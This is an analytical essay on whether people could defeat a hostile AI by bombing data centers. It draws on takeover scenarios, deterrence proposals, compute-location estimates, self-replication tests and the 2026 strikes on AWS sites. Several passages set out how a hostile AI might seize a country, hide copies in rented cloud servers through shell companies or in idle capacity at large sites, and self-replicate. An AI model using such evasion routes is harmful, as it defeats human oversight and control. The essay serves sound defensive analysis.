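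In a reply to readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI, Lee describes how an AI might fail to build an army even if it had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. Almost everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory is for. The AI would also have to recruit skilled workers, some of whom would realize they were building killer robots and tell the government. On a remote Pacific island, it would first need to build a port and an airport, which might take years, and the United States would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops around the world might produce many small arms, but Lee thinks a global war would also require heavy equipment that only larger operations could make. He accepts that a superintelligent AI might think of something he can't.

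The post on robot infrastructure gives its own answer to this, without superintelligence or microscopic machines. The AI first takes over a country, perhaps through a military coup or as the adviser to a puppet who wins an election. It rules through people so that other governments don't notice. Robots then build more robots, largely underground for secrecy and protection, until the AI can do without human workers. The post describes chip factories as the likely main difficulty and gives a rough guess of around a year for this stage. The AI attacks the rest of the world only after this stage is complete.

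Controlling a country would solve most of the problems on Lee's list, since the AI's government could issue permits and conscript workers. But the post concedes that the robot industry would have to grow comparable in size to the world economy and could be hard to hide, and that the country would be most vulnerable to outside strikes while building it. Going underground also rules out solar power. A year seems very short, given that experienced companies usually need at least two to build a single advanced chip factory. The post also says that other AIs might use the time to take over other countries.

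A hostile AI might do better to build its industry openly, as in Roko's scenario. If a company run by an AI sold cheap and useful robots, its customers would pay for the expansion and governments would compete to host the factories. Every site would have a permit, and the workers would have nothing unusual to report.

### Data centers in today's strategy debates

Some strategists already treat data centers as possible targets, although they have human rivals in mind. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modeled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

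Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned about superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that built it might dominate its rivals, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals would therefore have good reason to stop the project, first by sabotage or cyberattack and, if that failed, by attacking the data centers with missiles. If every government expected this, none would gain much by racing ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. They also want countries to build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war.

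This is a proposal, not the declared policy of any government, but the 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centers showed that weapons can reach the buildings. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi doubts the deterrence, which he says works only if every government takes superintelligence seriously and believes that its rivals would risk war to prevent it. North Korea bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it from getting nuclear weapons, and was right. Superintelligence is also much harder to define than a bomb, so governments would be tempted to pretend that nothing was happening. Zvi adds that missile attacks on many data centers would probably lead to full-scale war, and he doubts that a few months' delay from sabotage would be worth much.

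The best-known call for air strikes on data centers is in Yudkowsky's (2023) essay for Time magazine, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He proposes an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the big computing clusters and track every graphics chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, those inside it should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. The data center is "rogue" because the people building it are breaking the ban, and it does not yet contain a hostile AI.

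Article XII of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, would let member states use "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware" if they have credible evidence that somebody is trying to build a superintelligence in breach of the treaty. Force is a last resort, and except in emergencies states must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attacking state must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. The other members promise not to retaliate, but countries outside the treaty would not be bound by that promise.

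### Before the AI is loose

Yudkowsky's support for these strikes is consistent with his prediction that people would lose a war against a superintelligence, because the strikes are supposed to happen before one exists. While an AI is still being trained, its hardware sits in a building that people own and guard, and the AI cannot yet plan its own defense. Once the AI is finished and free, it may have copied its weights elsewhere, found allies and prepared for an attack. Israel followed similar logic when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, since a reactor is much easier to attack than a country with nuclear weapons.

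Yudkowsky also argues that people would get no second attempt, because nobody would survive a failure to learn from it. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that people could regain control of a powerful AI once it was loose. These proposals support the claim that data centers are practical targets and that striking one could stop a dangerous project. But they are poor evidence that bombing would still work late in a war, and neither Yudkowsky nor Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to.

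Strikes on the hardware of an already hostile AI therefore depend on early detection, which may be possible only in the narrow range of cases more serious than a laboratory mishap but short of a lost war. The draft treaty would have countries admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours and offer asylum to whistleblowers. These measures could expose people who were secretly training a forbidden model. They might be less likely to expose an AI that was secretly working for itself in a permitted data center, where the chips, the owner and the electricity bill would all look normal.

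People who knew they were under attack would still need to know where most of the AI's hardware was. Large training runs currently need concentrated and obvious data centers, but Zvi warns that this could change if developers accepted some loss of efficiency. The draft treaty would require the hardware to stay concentrated. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility, and no country could spread its chips over too many sites to monitor. An air force could use the inspectors' list of declared facilities to find targets. Smaller clusters could stay off the list, and on Karnofsky's figures each might run up to 160 copies of a human-level AI.

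The weapons would also have to keep working. One of titotal's readers imagined the AI launching the missile itself, and another thought it might learn to scramble missile guidance systems. Lee proposes keeping AI out of weapons and other key infrastructure, though he admits that people may lack the foresight and discipline to do it. Commanders would also need reports they could trust, and they would have to be willing to act on them before the danger was certain. Zvi notes that the history of preemptive war includes many threats that governments failed to act on and others that did not exist.

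## How much of an AI's hardware stands at sites that can be found

Nobody has drawn up the draft treaty's list of declared data centers, but the research group Epoch AI keeps a partial list of AI data centers in a public database, based on satellite images, permits and company statements. Its latest count covers 99 sites, whose computing equipment could draw 15.7 gigawatts. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

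Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 46 percent of the world's running AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. People who think air strikes would work can point out that a private group found this much using public sources, and that governments have better ones. Skeptics can respond that the database is still estimated to miss about half of the compute.

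### What shows from outside

Large AI data centers are easy to recognize because they have to get rid of so much heat. They usually have cooling units around the building or on the roof, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories lack. The generators normally need an air-quality permit, and local governments often publish the applications. Sometimes researchers start with little more than the name of a county and look through recent images for freshly cleared land and a company's usual style of building.

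Smaller sites are harder to find. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the database is meant to cover sites that will reach roughly 100 megawatts, with a lower threshold outside the United States, and it mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. The secret base discussed earlier, with 10,000 chips and about seven megawatts, would fall far below the threshold. Some larger buildings also go unanalyzed. One standard Amazon design can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside, though Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts the same data, counts only three Chinese sites among 86 and attributes the low number to the limits of open sources.

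The share that outsiders can locate has risen quickly. Epoch AI's database opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites that held about 15 percent of the world's compute, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Most of that rise came from more searching, so it isn't evidence that the hardware has become more concentrated. The next 13 sites added only two percentage points, although the world total was also growing.

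A satellite image also shows little about what the chips inside are doing. The researchers often don't know which company uses a site, or how much of it, because the rental deals are secret. A hostile AI that took over one percent of the largest known data center would have nearly 15,000 H100-equivalents, and the building would look the same as before.

### A total for late 2026

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates that companies had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that the equivalent of about 16 million were running. The rest were on their way to data centers or waiting to be installed. Chips that haven't been installed can't run an AI, but any still in transit or stored elsewhere would survive the bombing of every known data center.

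Those totals are now out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation would grow to about 42 million by the end of 2026. The tracked sites give a second estimate. The five largest have about 4.9 million H100-equivalents and 4.4 gigawatts, or a little over a million per gigawatt. Smaller and older sites probably have less efficient chips, so at a slightly lower one million per gigawatt, all 99 sites would have about 16 million. If that is 46 percent of the total, the world has about 34 million. An estimate of 35 million is roughly consistent with both methods, but the confidence interval for the 46 percent gives a range of 20 to 52 million.

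On that total, the largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has about 4 percent of the world's AI compute, and the top five have about 14 percent. The largest site's share seems to be growing. At the end of 2025, the largest site had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 percent of the AI compute then running. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is a 3.3-fold increase each year, which is faster than the world total has grown. Meta's Hyperion, the largest site projected for the start of 2028, would have about 3.7 million H100-equivalents. If both trends continue, an attacker could destroy a larger share of the total at a single site, but the amount of compute outside the top sites would still grow every year.

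These figures also change fast enough to make a target list unreliable. The estimate for Colossus 2 was 946 megawatts in early November and is 1,246 in the latest count. The 300-megawatt increase, whether it came from new equipment or a better estimate, is equivalent to a large data center.

### The other half

If the 99 sites have 46 percent, about 19 million H100-equivalents are somewhere else. At a million per gigawatt, they would need 19 gigawatts, enough to fill 380 sites of 50 megawatts or 3,800 sites of five megawatts. The real mix of sizes is unknown, but even 380 is almost four times the number of sites the database now tracks.

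Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that no definitive breakdown by owner exists. Part of the remainder must be smaller or older sites of the big technology companies. Much of the rest belongs to "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The largest, CoreWeave, had 850 megawatts of active capacity, and there are dozens more. Projects backed by governments outside the United States made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though companies appear to own most of that hardware. Other businesses buy servers to keep their data private, and national laboratories and universities run their own machines for research.

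Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so its total excludes consumer hardware such as the graphics cards in gaming computers. There are a great many of those cards, but each has little memory, which matters more than their number.

A government would find the unlisted half easier to locate than a research group does. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. All five are American companies with asset registers and electricity bills, so a US president could ask them where most of the chips were. Their records would be useful as long as the AI had not altered them, and a company that handed over its records could usually switch off its servers as well.

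AI hardware is also easier to find because most of it is in a few countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. But official records can miss a lot of hardware. The same page estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 in breach of US export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

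The smugglers got their chips using money and ordinary companies, so an AI with human helpers could presumably do the same. But the smugglers mainly had to deceive customs officers and suppliers. Their chips still draw power from a metered grid, and the Chinese authorities may know where the chips are.

Claims of a much larger hidden reserve in China are less well supported. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares an official total of 1,882 exaflops, or billion billion calculations per second, with the country's entries in a public ranking of supercomputers, but warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. If the official total counts 16-bit calculations, of which an H100 performs about a quadrillion per second, it equals about 1.9 million H100s, close to the roughly two million that the smuggling estimate implies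 for all of China. The factor of 6,000 mostly reflects how little of China's hardware appears in the ranking.

### The hardware behind one copy

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so the best public guide is Kimi K3, whose weights fill 1.56 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 20 chips, and the data the model stores while processing a long text brings the number to 22. That requires three standard servers with eight chips each. AMD ran the model on only eight of its own chips because each had several times as much memory.

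The 16 H100s that the draft treaty would leave unlisted could not hold one copy of a model this size, let alone run the 160 copies that Karnofsky's figures allow. Sixteen H100s hold 1.28 terabytes, too little for Kimi K3 or even the heavily compressed version of its successor. The treaty's limit would therefore keep today's strongest open-weight models off undeclared clusters, unless the clusters' owners ran them very slowly from ordinary memory or disks. Smaller and weaker models could still run on these clusters, and a future model might do more with less memory.

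Twenty-four chips can run the model, but inefficiently. A chip has to fetch weights from its memory for each token, or fragment of text, that the model produces. If many requests need the same weights at the same moment, one fetch can serve all of them. A larger group of chips, such as the 64 or more that Moonshot recommends, can also spread out the model's specialist blocks so that each chip keeps a few of them busy. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* describes 384 linked Huawei processors as roughly the right unit for DeepSeek V4, another large Chinese model. By its figures, each such unit would draw about 550 kilowatts.

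Newer hardware is improving faster at running AI agents than at plain calculation. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running agents, taking into account memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain calculating capacity grew 2.6-fold. So an H100-equivalent in a new, tightly linked machine can do more for an AI than one in an old server. The hardware most likely to escape a bombing campaign, in small server rooms and university basements, would often be older.

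### What 1 percent could run

Suppose that the world has 35 million H100-equivalents, each with an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, and that the surviving chips are in groups of 24, close together. Each group holds one set of Kimi K3's weights and runs up to 64 copies at a time, the limit in AMD's test settings. Suppose also that every surviving chip works for the hostile AI, which greatly overstates how many it would control. The table gives the resulting upper limits.

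| Compute destroyed | H100-equivalents left | Groups of 24 | Copies, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 million | 1.5 million | 93 million |
| All 99 tracked sites (46%) | 19 million | 790,000 | 50 million |
| 90% | 3.5 million | 146,000 | 9 million |
| 99% | 350,000 | 15,000 | 930,000 |
| 99.9% | 35,000 | 1,500 | 93,000 |

The older published figures are smaller but lead to the same conclusion. Of 20 million H100-equivalents, 44 percent were at 86 tracked sites, so destroying those sites would leave about 11 million. Destroying 99 percent of the 20 million would leave 200,000, enough for 25,000 eight-chip servers, or about 8,300 groups of three servers that could each hold Kimi K3.

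Bombing every AI data center that the public can find would thus roughly halve the number of copies. That is a modest result for an enormous campaign, and a hostile AI might make up for the loss with better software. To reduce the number of copies a hundredfold, people would also have to find and destroy or switch off almost all of the smaller sites. The remaining hardware could still run nearly a million copies, with about as much compute as the world's largest data center had in October 2025.

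A loss on that scale would still change the war, because 930,000 copies could not do the work of a civilization, as Karnofsky's several hundred million might. The AI would also have to choose between many slow copies and fewer fast ones, because a chip that serves 64 requests at once usually runs each more slowly than it could run one alone. Strikes can reduce the number and speed of an AI's copies by factors of ten or a hundred without eliminating it. Each further tenfold reduction would require finding smaller and better-hidden machines, and the reductions would last only until somebody replaced the destroyed hardware.

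The table is too pessimistic because it assumes that all surviving chips would serve the AI. Most chips are used for other things. OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped AI developers together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI. Much of the rest ran services such as advertising systems and video recommendations. If one company's model turned hostile, most of its copies would start out on that company's share of the compute. To use the rest, it would have to rent it, steal it or persuade people to give it access.

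That would be much harder after a 99 percent loss than it is now. Demand alone had already raised the hourly price of AI chips by about 30 percent by May 2026. If 99 of every 100 chips disappeared, hospitals, armies and banks would compete for the remaining one, and its owner would want to know who was using it. People would also want some of the surviving hardware to run their own AIs, which could help with the search. Bombers can spare those machines only if somebody knows which AI is running where.

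### Scattered machines as a substitute

For running copies of an AI, a few thousand server rooms are a fairly good substitute for one large data center, although small groups of chips are less efficient. Once a group of 24 chips holds the weights, its copies can work without a fast link to other groups. They can coordinate by sending messages over an ordinary internet connection.

Spreading a single set of weights over many homes works far less well. A gaming card commonly has 16 gigabytes of memory or less, so Kimi K3's weights would fill about a hundred. Each card could hold a slice of the model and pass its results to the next over the internet. If each step took 20 milliseconds, one token would take two seconds. A million-token agent task would then last 23 days, compared with less than six hours at 50 tokens a second. The cards could work on other requests in the meantime, so total output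 would fall less than the speed of each copy. But a single missing card would interrupt the chain. If each computer were online 99 percent of the time, all hundred would be available together only 37 percent of the time, unless the AI kept spares.

Training over the internet would be harder still, because the chips ordinarily exchange updates after every step and adjust their weights together. An H100 can exchange data with neighboring chips about 7,000 times as fast as a gigabit internet line allows. If each set of updates were the size of Kimi K3's weights, which take three and a half hours to send over such a line, sending the updates for a training run of 100,000 steps would take 40 years.

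Researchers have found a way around much of this. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind let eight groups of chips train separately and exchange results only every 500 steps. The resulting model was as good as one trained with constant communication. That schedule would cut the 40 years in the example to about 29 days, and a 2025 follow-up, *Streaming DiLoCo*, reduced the necessary bandwidth further. The experiments used models with at most a few billion parameters, tiny by current standards. Each group also has to hold the whole model plus working data several times its size, so the method can link server rooms, but gaming computers would be of little use.

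The startup Prime Intellect tried something closer to the scattered case with INTELLECT-2, which it released in May 2025. Contributors in different parts of the world helped to train an existing open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the training strengthens whatever worked. Separate machines can make the attempts without communicating with one another, so the method suits slow connections. The result shows that people can improve a mid-sized model this way, but not that anyone could build a leading one from scratch.

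Large companies have their own reasons to spread training out, since one location may not have enough electricity. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across several buildings and campuses as a growing industry focus. Fast private connections link these campuses, and each is large enough for satellites to find. An attacker would have to hit more sites to stop a training run, but would know where they were.

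A hostile AI driven off the big sites could therefore probably keep running copies of itself, and perhaps improve them slowly. Training a much stronger successor would be difficult until it regained a large, well-connected site.

### Bills and owners

Small sites are hard to see from orbit, but the people who pay for them can still detect their use. Servers, networks and cooling roughly double the 700 watts that an H100 chip draws, so 24 of them need about 34 kilowatts, about as much as 30 American homes. Running them all year at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $35,000, and the chips cost about $750,000 in 2025. A company that had left such a machine idle would probably notice if it suddenly ran day and night.

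A hostile AI could avoid the risks of stealing compute by renting it. Cloud companies expect customers to use chips around the clock, and many customers would object if a company inspected what they were running. An AI with a shell company and a working bank account would look like an ordinary customer. Investigators would have to look for suspicious payments and identities, because heavy power use would not be evidence of wrongdoing.

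Large sites may also be good hiding places. Because of idle time and maintenance, the data centers in the database typically draw an average of only 60 to 80 percent of their capacity. An AI that controlled a company's scheduling software might use some of the unused capacity. On the table's assumptions, 1 percent of Colossus 2 would hold more than 600 groups of 24 chips and nearly 40,000 copies of the AI, and the increase of about 12 megawatts could be hard to distinguish from normal daily changes in power use. Such an AI would not need secret bases, but it would be easy to destroy once people knew about it, because the site's location is already on the public list.

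### Tests of self-copying

All of this assumes that an AI can get onto machines that its makers never assigned to it and stay there. Tests from 2025 suggest that models were learning the individual skills this requires but did not yet have all of them.

At Fudan University in China, Xudong Pan and colleagues (2025) gave 32 AI systems the tools to operate a computer and asked them to copy themselves. Eleven started a separate, working copy. Anyone can download models of this kind, and the systems already had access to their own weights, so nothing had to be stolen. The experiments show that copying itself is no great obstacle for an AI that has its weights and suitable hardware.

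*RepliBench* (2025), by Sid Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, splits the problem into 86 tasks, which cover obtaining money, computers and weights, starting copies and keeping them running. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when given ten tries at each task. It could rent cloud computers and obtain weights from systems with simple protections. It had trouble with the identity checks some providers require and with setting up copies that would keep running for a long time.

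Those weaknesses matter most for surviving a hunt, because a copy that fails after a day gives an AI little protection. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet is nearly two years old, and models have since become far better at long tasks. The same institute reported in December 2025 that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent. It had not seen models try to replicate unprompted, and it thought real attempts were unlikely to succeed.

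The tests also took place in controlled settings, with nobody looking for the copies. An AI under attack would need to keep its accounts open while cloud companies were closing suspicious ones, and to find groups of two dozen well-connected chips when those were scarce. But it would have many copies trying at once, and only some would need to succeed.

### What would settle the point

Better counts would narrow the disagreement fastest. The 30 to 79 percent interval is so wide that most of the hardware could be at known sites, or most of it could be elsewhere. Governments could replace this estimate with a nearly complete count by collecting the addresses of the five largest owners' data centers and requiring the neoclouds to report theirs. They would also need to know how much of the computing at each site its operator could account for, because an address does not show whether hardware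 there is being used secretly.

Another useful number is the minimum hardware needed to run a model of a given ability at a practical speed. If that fell from 24 H100s to one, the surviving 1 percent in the table could run 24 times as many groups, and an AI could take refuge on much more of the world's ordinary equipment. Researchers could track this minimum every year using open-weight models, along with the largest model trained over ordinary internet lines.

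The most direct test would be to release an AI in a closed network with realistic identity checks, electricity bills and suspicious computer owners, and have a team try to find and remove its copies. Researchers would measure how long the copies lasted and whether they spread faster than the team removed them. If each copy produced more than one lasting successor before the team found it, destroying 99 percent of the hardware would only delay the AI, but if it produced fewer, the surviving copies would eventually die out without further strikes.

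## How long the damage from strikes would last

Bombing a data center stops the copies of an AI running there, but only until somebody repairs the building or gets new chips working elsewhere. People might win the war in the meantime if that took years, but they would have to keep bombing if it took weeks.

### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another drone exploded near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which called this the first confirmed military attack on a "hyperscale" cloud provider, one of the few companies that run very large data centers around the world.

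AWS divides its data centers into regions, and each region into availability zones with separate power, cooling and network connections. A region should keep working if one zone fails. The UAE region lost two of its three zones at once, which was more than its design allowed for. The strikes disrupted about 60 services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Several large banks, two payment companies and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app, had outages.

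The explosions did only part of the damage. They also started fires. Firefighters shut off the power and the generators, and the buildings' fire suppression systems soaked some of the equipment. AWS then had to wait for official permission to turn the power back on.

Two months later, AWS said some customers' systems in the UAE were still working normally. In the first days, its engineers restored part of the storage and database services by changing software, without waiting for building repairs. But according to DroneXL (2026), AWS was still limiting how many new virtual servers customers could start, because the damaged zones had no working machines to run them. A hostile AI in that position would have its files back but would struggle to start more copies.

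AWS told customers to restore their systems from remote backups and run them in other parts of the world, and most eventually did. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, describes the exceptions, such as banks, health care providers and government agencies that had to keep their data inside the country by law and so could only wait.

AWS's repair estimates kept getting longer. On March 1, it expected to reconnect the first zone within "several hours", according to 404 Media. A day later the estimate was at least a day. By April 30 it was several months, and Tech Newsday (2026) wrote in *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* that full recovery could take nearly half a year. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that on September 15 AWS gave up on recovering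 data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in the UAE zone it had once expected to reconnect within hours. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones, including the one that the first strikes had missed, and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

Further attacks explain some of the delay. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again in late March, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. Network World's *Amazon Middle East datacenter suffers second drone hit* (2026) reports that another strike on April 1 started a fire. Markovic writes that the loss of a second zone in April took the whole Bahrain region offline, but Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* describes both regions as still partly operational that spring.

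Amazon also had reasons not to hurry. There was only an uneasy truce, so Iran might have struck again during the repairs, and a chip shortage threatened to delay replacement parts. The company could serve most customers from elsewhere, and it planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The six months that the damaged sites were out of service may therefore be much longer than the repairs had to take.

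The strikes show that cheap weapons can disable a data center for half a year or more. Iran said it hit Bahrain to hurt the US military, but it is less clear whether the strikes did so. Kahn (2026) notes in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the US military runs some of its work on AWS, including an AI model for intelligence tasks, but that outsiders did not know whether the attacks had affected that work.

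The case is a poor guide to a war against an AI in other ways. These were ordinary cloud sites with backups elsewhere, and no hostile AI was involved. The data lost permanently had existed nowhere else, so an AI that had stored its weights in several places would avoid that loss. Amazon's customers could rent replacement servers openly because Amazon wanted their business, but cloud companies would try to turn away a known hostile AI.

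### Ball bearings and oil

The Second World War offers better evidence of what happens when the owner of a bombed industry is desperate to restore it. After the war, investigators from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey examined German factory records and questioned the officials in charge. The Survey's 1945 summary report on the European war covers two campaigns with very different outcomes.

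Ball bearings looked like an ideal target because almost every engine and vehicle needed them, and about half of Germany's output came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt. On August 17, 1943, some 200 American bombers severely damaged the plants, and Schweinfurt's output in September was only 35 percent of its earlier level. A second raid on October 14 again caused severe damage, but the Germans shot down 62 of the 228 bombers and damaged another 138. The Americans could not sustain such losses and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

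Germany used the pause to spread production over more places, under a new official with sweeping powers to requisition workers and materials. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing, and manufacturers drew on large stocks. The bombs had damaged the buildings much more than the machines inside them, so workers could soon use many of the machines again. The Allies bombed the industry several more times, but by the autumn of 1944 it was producing as much as before the first raid. The Survey found no evidence that the raids had measurably reduced essential war production.

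The campaign against Germany's synthetic oil plants, which made oil mainly from coal, began in May 1944. The plants' output fell from an average of 316,000 tons a month before the campaign to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. Their output of aviation gasoline fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September.

Germany tried just as hard to save the oil plants, with up to 350,000 people working on repairs, dispersal and underground replacements. At Leuna, the largest plant, a raid on May 12 stopped production, but several thousand workers had the plant partly running again in about ten days. A raid on May 28 stopped it for less than a week, and by early July it was back at 75 percent of capacity. But the Allies attacked Leuna 22 times over about a year, dropping 18,328 tons of bombs, one and a half times what they used against the entire ball-bearing industry. From the first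 attack to the end of the war, the plant averaged 9 percent of capacity.

Repeated strikes mattered most, but the oil industry was also harder to save than the bearing industry. Oil plants were huge and hard to split up and move, and their underground replacements had produced nothing by the end of the war. Stocks of oil also gave less protection than stocks of bearings, because an army burns fuel every day, while a bearing lasts a long time once fitted.

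Servers are like bearing machinery in that trucks can move them and many may still work after the hall around them is wrecked, though electronics withstand fire and water less well than machine tools do. Companies also have hardware in reserve, since at the end of 2025 they had bought about a quarter more compute than they were running. Electricity is more like fuel because an AI can store very little of it, so repeated attacks on the power supply could keep the AI weak even if most of its chips survived.

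In Bahrain, too, the later strikes did more damage than the first, which had disabled only one zone. Owners also respond to attacks, and by September the UAE was considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. These would protect the chips only if they were finished before the next war, and they would still need power and cooling from outside.

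### A model of strike delays

In 2026 a researcher published a quantitative model to test the deterrence proposal of Hendrycks and colleagues. It estimates how long a campaign of strikes today would delay either side, the United States or China, on the way to superintelligence.

The author first sets the amount of "effective compute" that a country would need to train the AI. Effective compute is the amount of calculation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so if researchers halve the calculation needed for the same result, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. The author then projects how much hardware each country will have, using a published forecast of chip production and Epoch AI's data on existing clusters. Part of the model, taken from the AI Futures Project, predicts how fast the methods will improve. The rate of improvement also depends on hardware, because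 researchers need chips for their experiments. Finally, the author removes some of the hardware at a chosen date and calculates how much later the country reaches the required effective compute.

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either the largest data centers or the chip supply chain | Very little delay from hitting data centers, but a peak delay nearly ten times as long from hitting the supply chain |
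| Medium | Both | Not much more peak delay, but strikes stay effective until a later date |
| Maximal | Both, followed by 90 percent of new compute every month | Much more effective than a single round of strikes |

The author puts the delay at roughly one to five years. If the attack comes in the final year before superintelligence, the delay is at most three years in every scenario.

Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's compute makes so little difference because most of the chips a future AI will use do not exist yet. The table shows this with a much simpler calculation, in which compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI found for the world as a whole, buildings and electricity are always available for new chips, and no chips wear out. Compute on the day of the strike is set at 100.

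| | Right after the strike | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strike | 100 | 260 | 676 |
| 90% of compute destroyed, deliveries continue | 10 | 170 | 586 |
| 90% of compute destroyed, then 90% of each delivery | 10 | 26 | 68 |
| Deliveries stop, data centers untouched | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 90% of compute destroyed and deliveries stop | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A country that lost 90 percent of its compute would be back at its old level in about eight months if deliveries continued. After two years it would have 87 percent of what it had planned, putting it less than two months behind schedule. Stopping deliveries without a strike would not reduce its compute on the first day, but would leave it with 38 percent of its planned compute after a year and 15 percent after two.

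Attacking the supply chain works best early, but at that stage few people have seen convincing evidence of danger. By the time a government is alarmed enough by powerful models to consider war, most of the chips needed for superintelligence may already be in data centers. The attacker would then have to strike the data centers themselves.

The country under attack can also pool its remaining chips. The author assumes that the government gives nine tenths of all surviving and new chips to the leading AI company, which stops serving customers and uses everything for research. In the model, 37 percent of the leading company's compute initially goes to customers. If the company had 12 percent of the country's compute before the strike, its research would have used about 7.6 percent of the national total. If the strike destroyed 90 percent of the country's chips, the company would get nine tenths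 of the remainder, or 9 percent of the original total, so it would have slightly more compute for research than before. Pooling therefore nearly cancels out a medium strike in the model. After an attack on the supply chain alone, pooling can leave the leading company better off than if nobody had attacked.

These results depend on the country continuing its building plans. The author admits that investors and insurers might not want to fund or insure data centers likely to be bombed, though a government could pay instead. The Gulf strikes did not stop Amazon from building elsewhere. In late summer 2026 it announced another $6 billion data center campus in Louisiana, but Louisiana is far from Iran, so this is weak evidence that companies would keep building in places at risk of attack.

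Delaying research is also only one measure of a strike's success. A strike that barely changed the date of superintelligence would still shut down 90 percent of the copies running at the time, and in the simple calculation their number would take about eight months to recover. Those eight months could decide a war, even if they may not matter much in a ten-year technology race.

### When the enemy cannot order new chips

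At the hosted stage, a hostile AI can't order factories to make chips or citizens to rebuild, as a state at war can. People own the fabs, trucks and power lines, so they could keep the new chips for themselves. The AI would be left with whatever survived the bombing, as in the table's last row. Pooling would also work against it, since a government that took control of the surviving data centers would be taking them away from the AI.

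The AI's losses could therefore be permanent, but only if people kept it off the computers they built next. They would want their banks, hospitals and search engines back, and hidden copies of the AI could run in any new data center built for these services. If a tenth of new chips ended up working for the AI through theft, fraud or smuggling, its compute would follow the third row. An AI that started with 100 units of compute would have 10 after the strike, 26 a year later and 68 the year after that. To recover that much, it would need a tenth of an enormous supply of chips.

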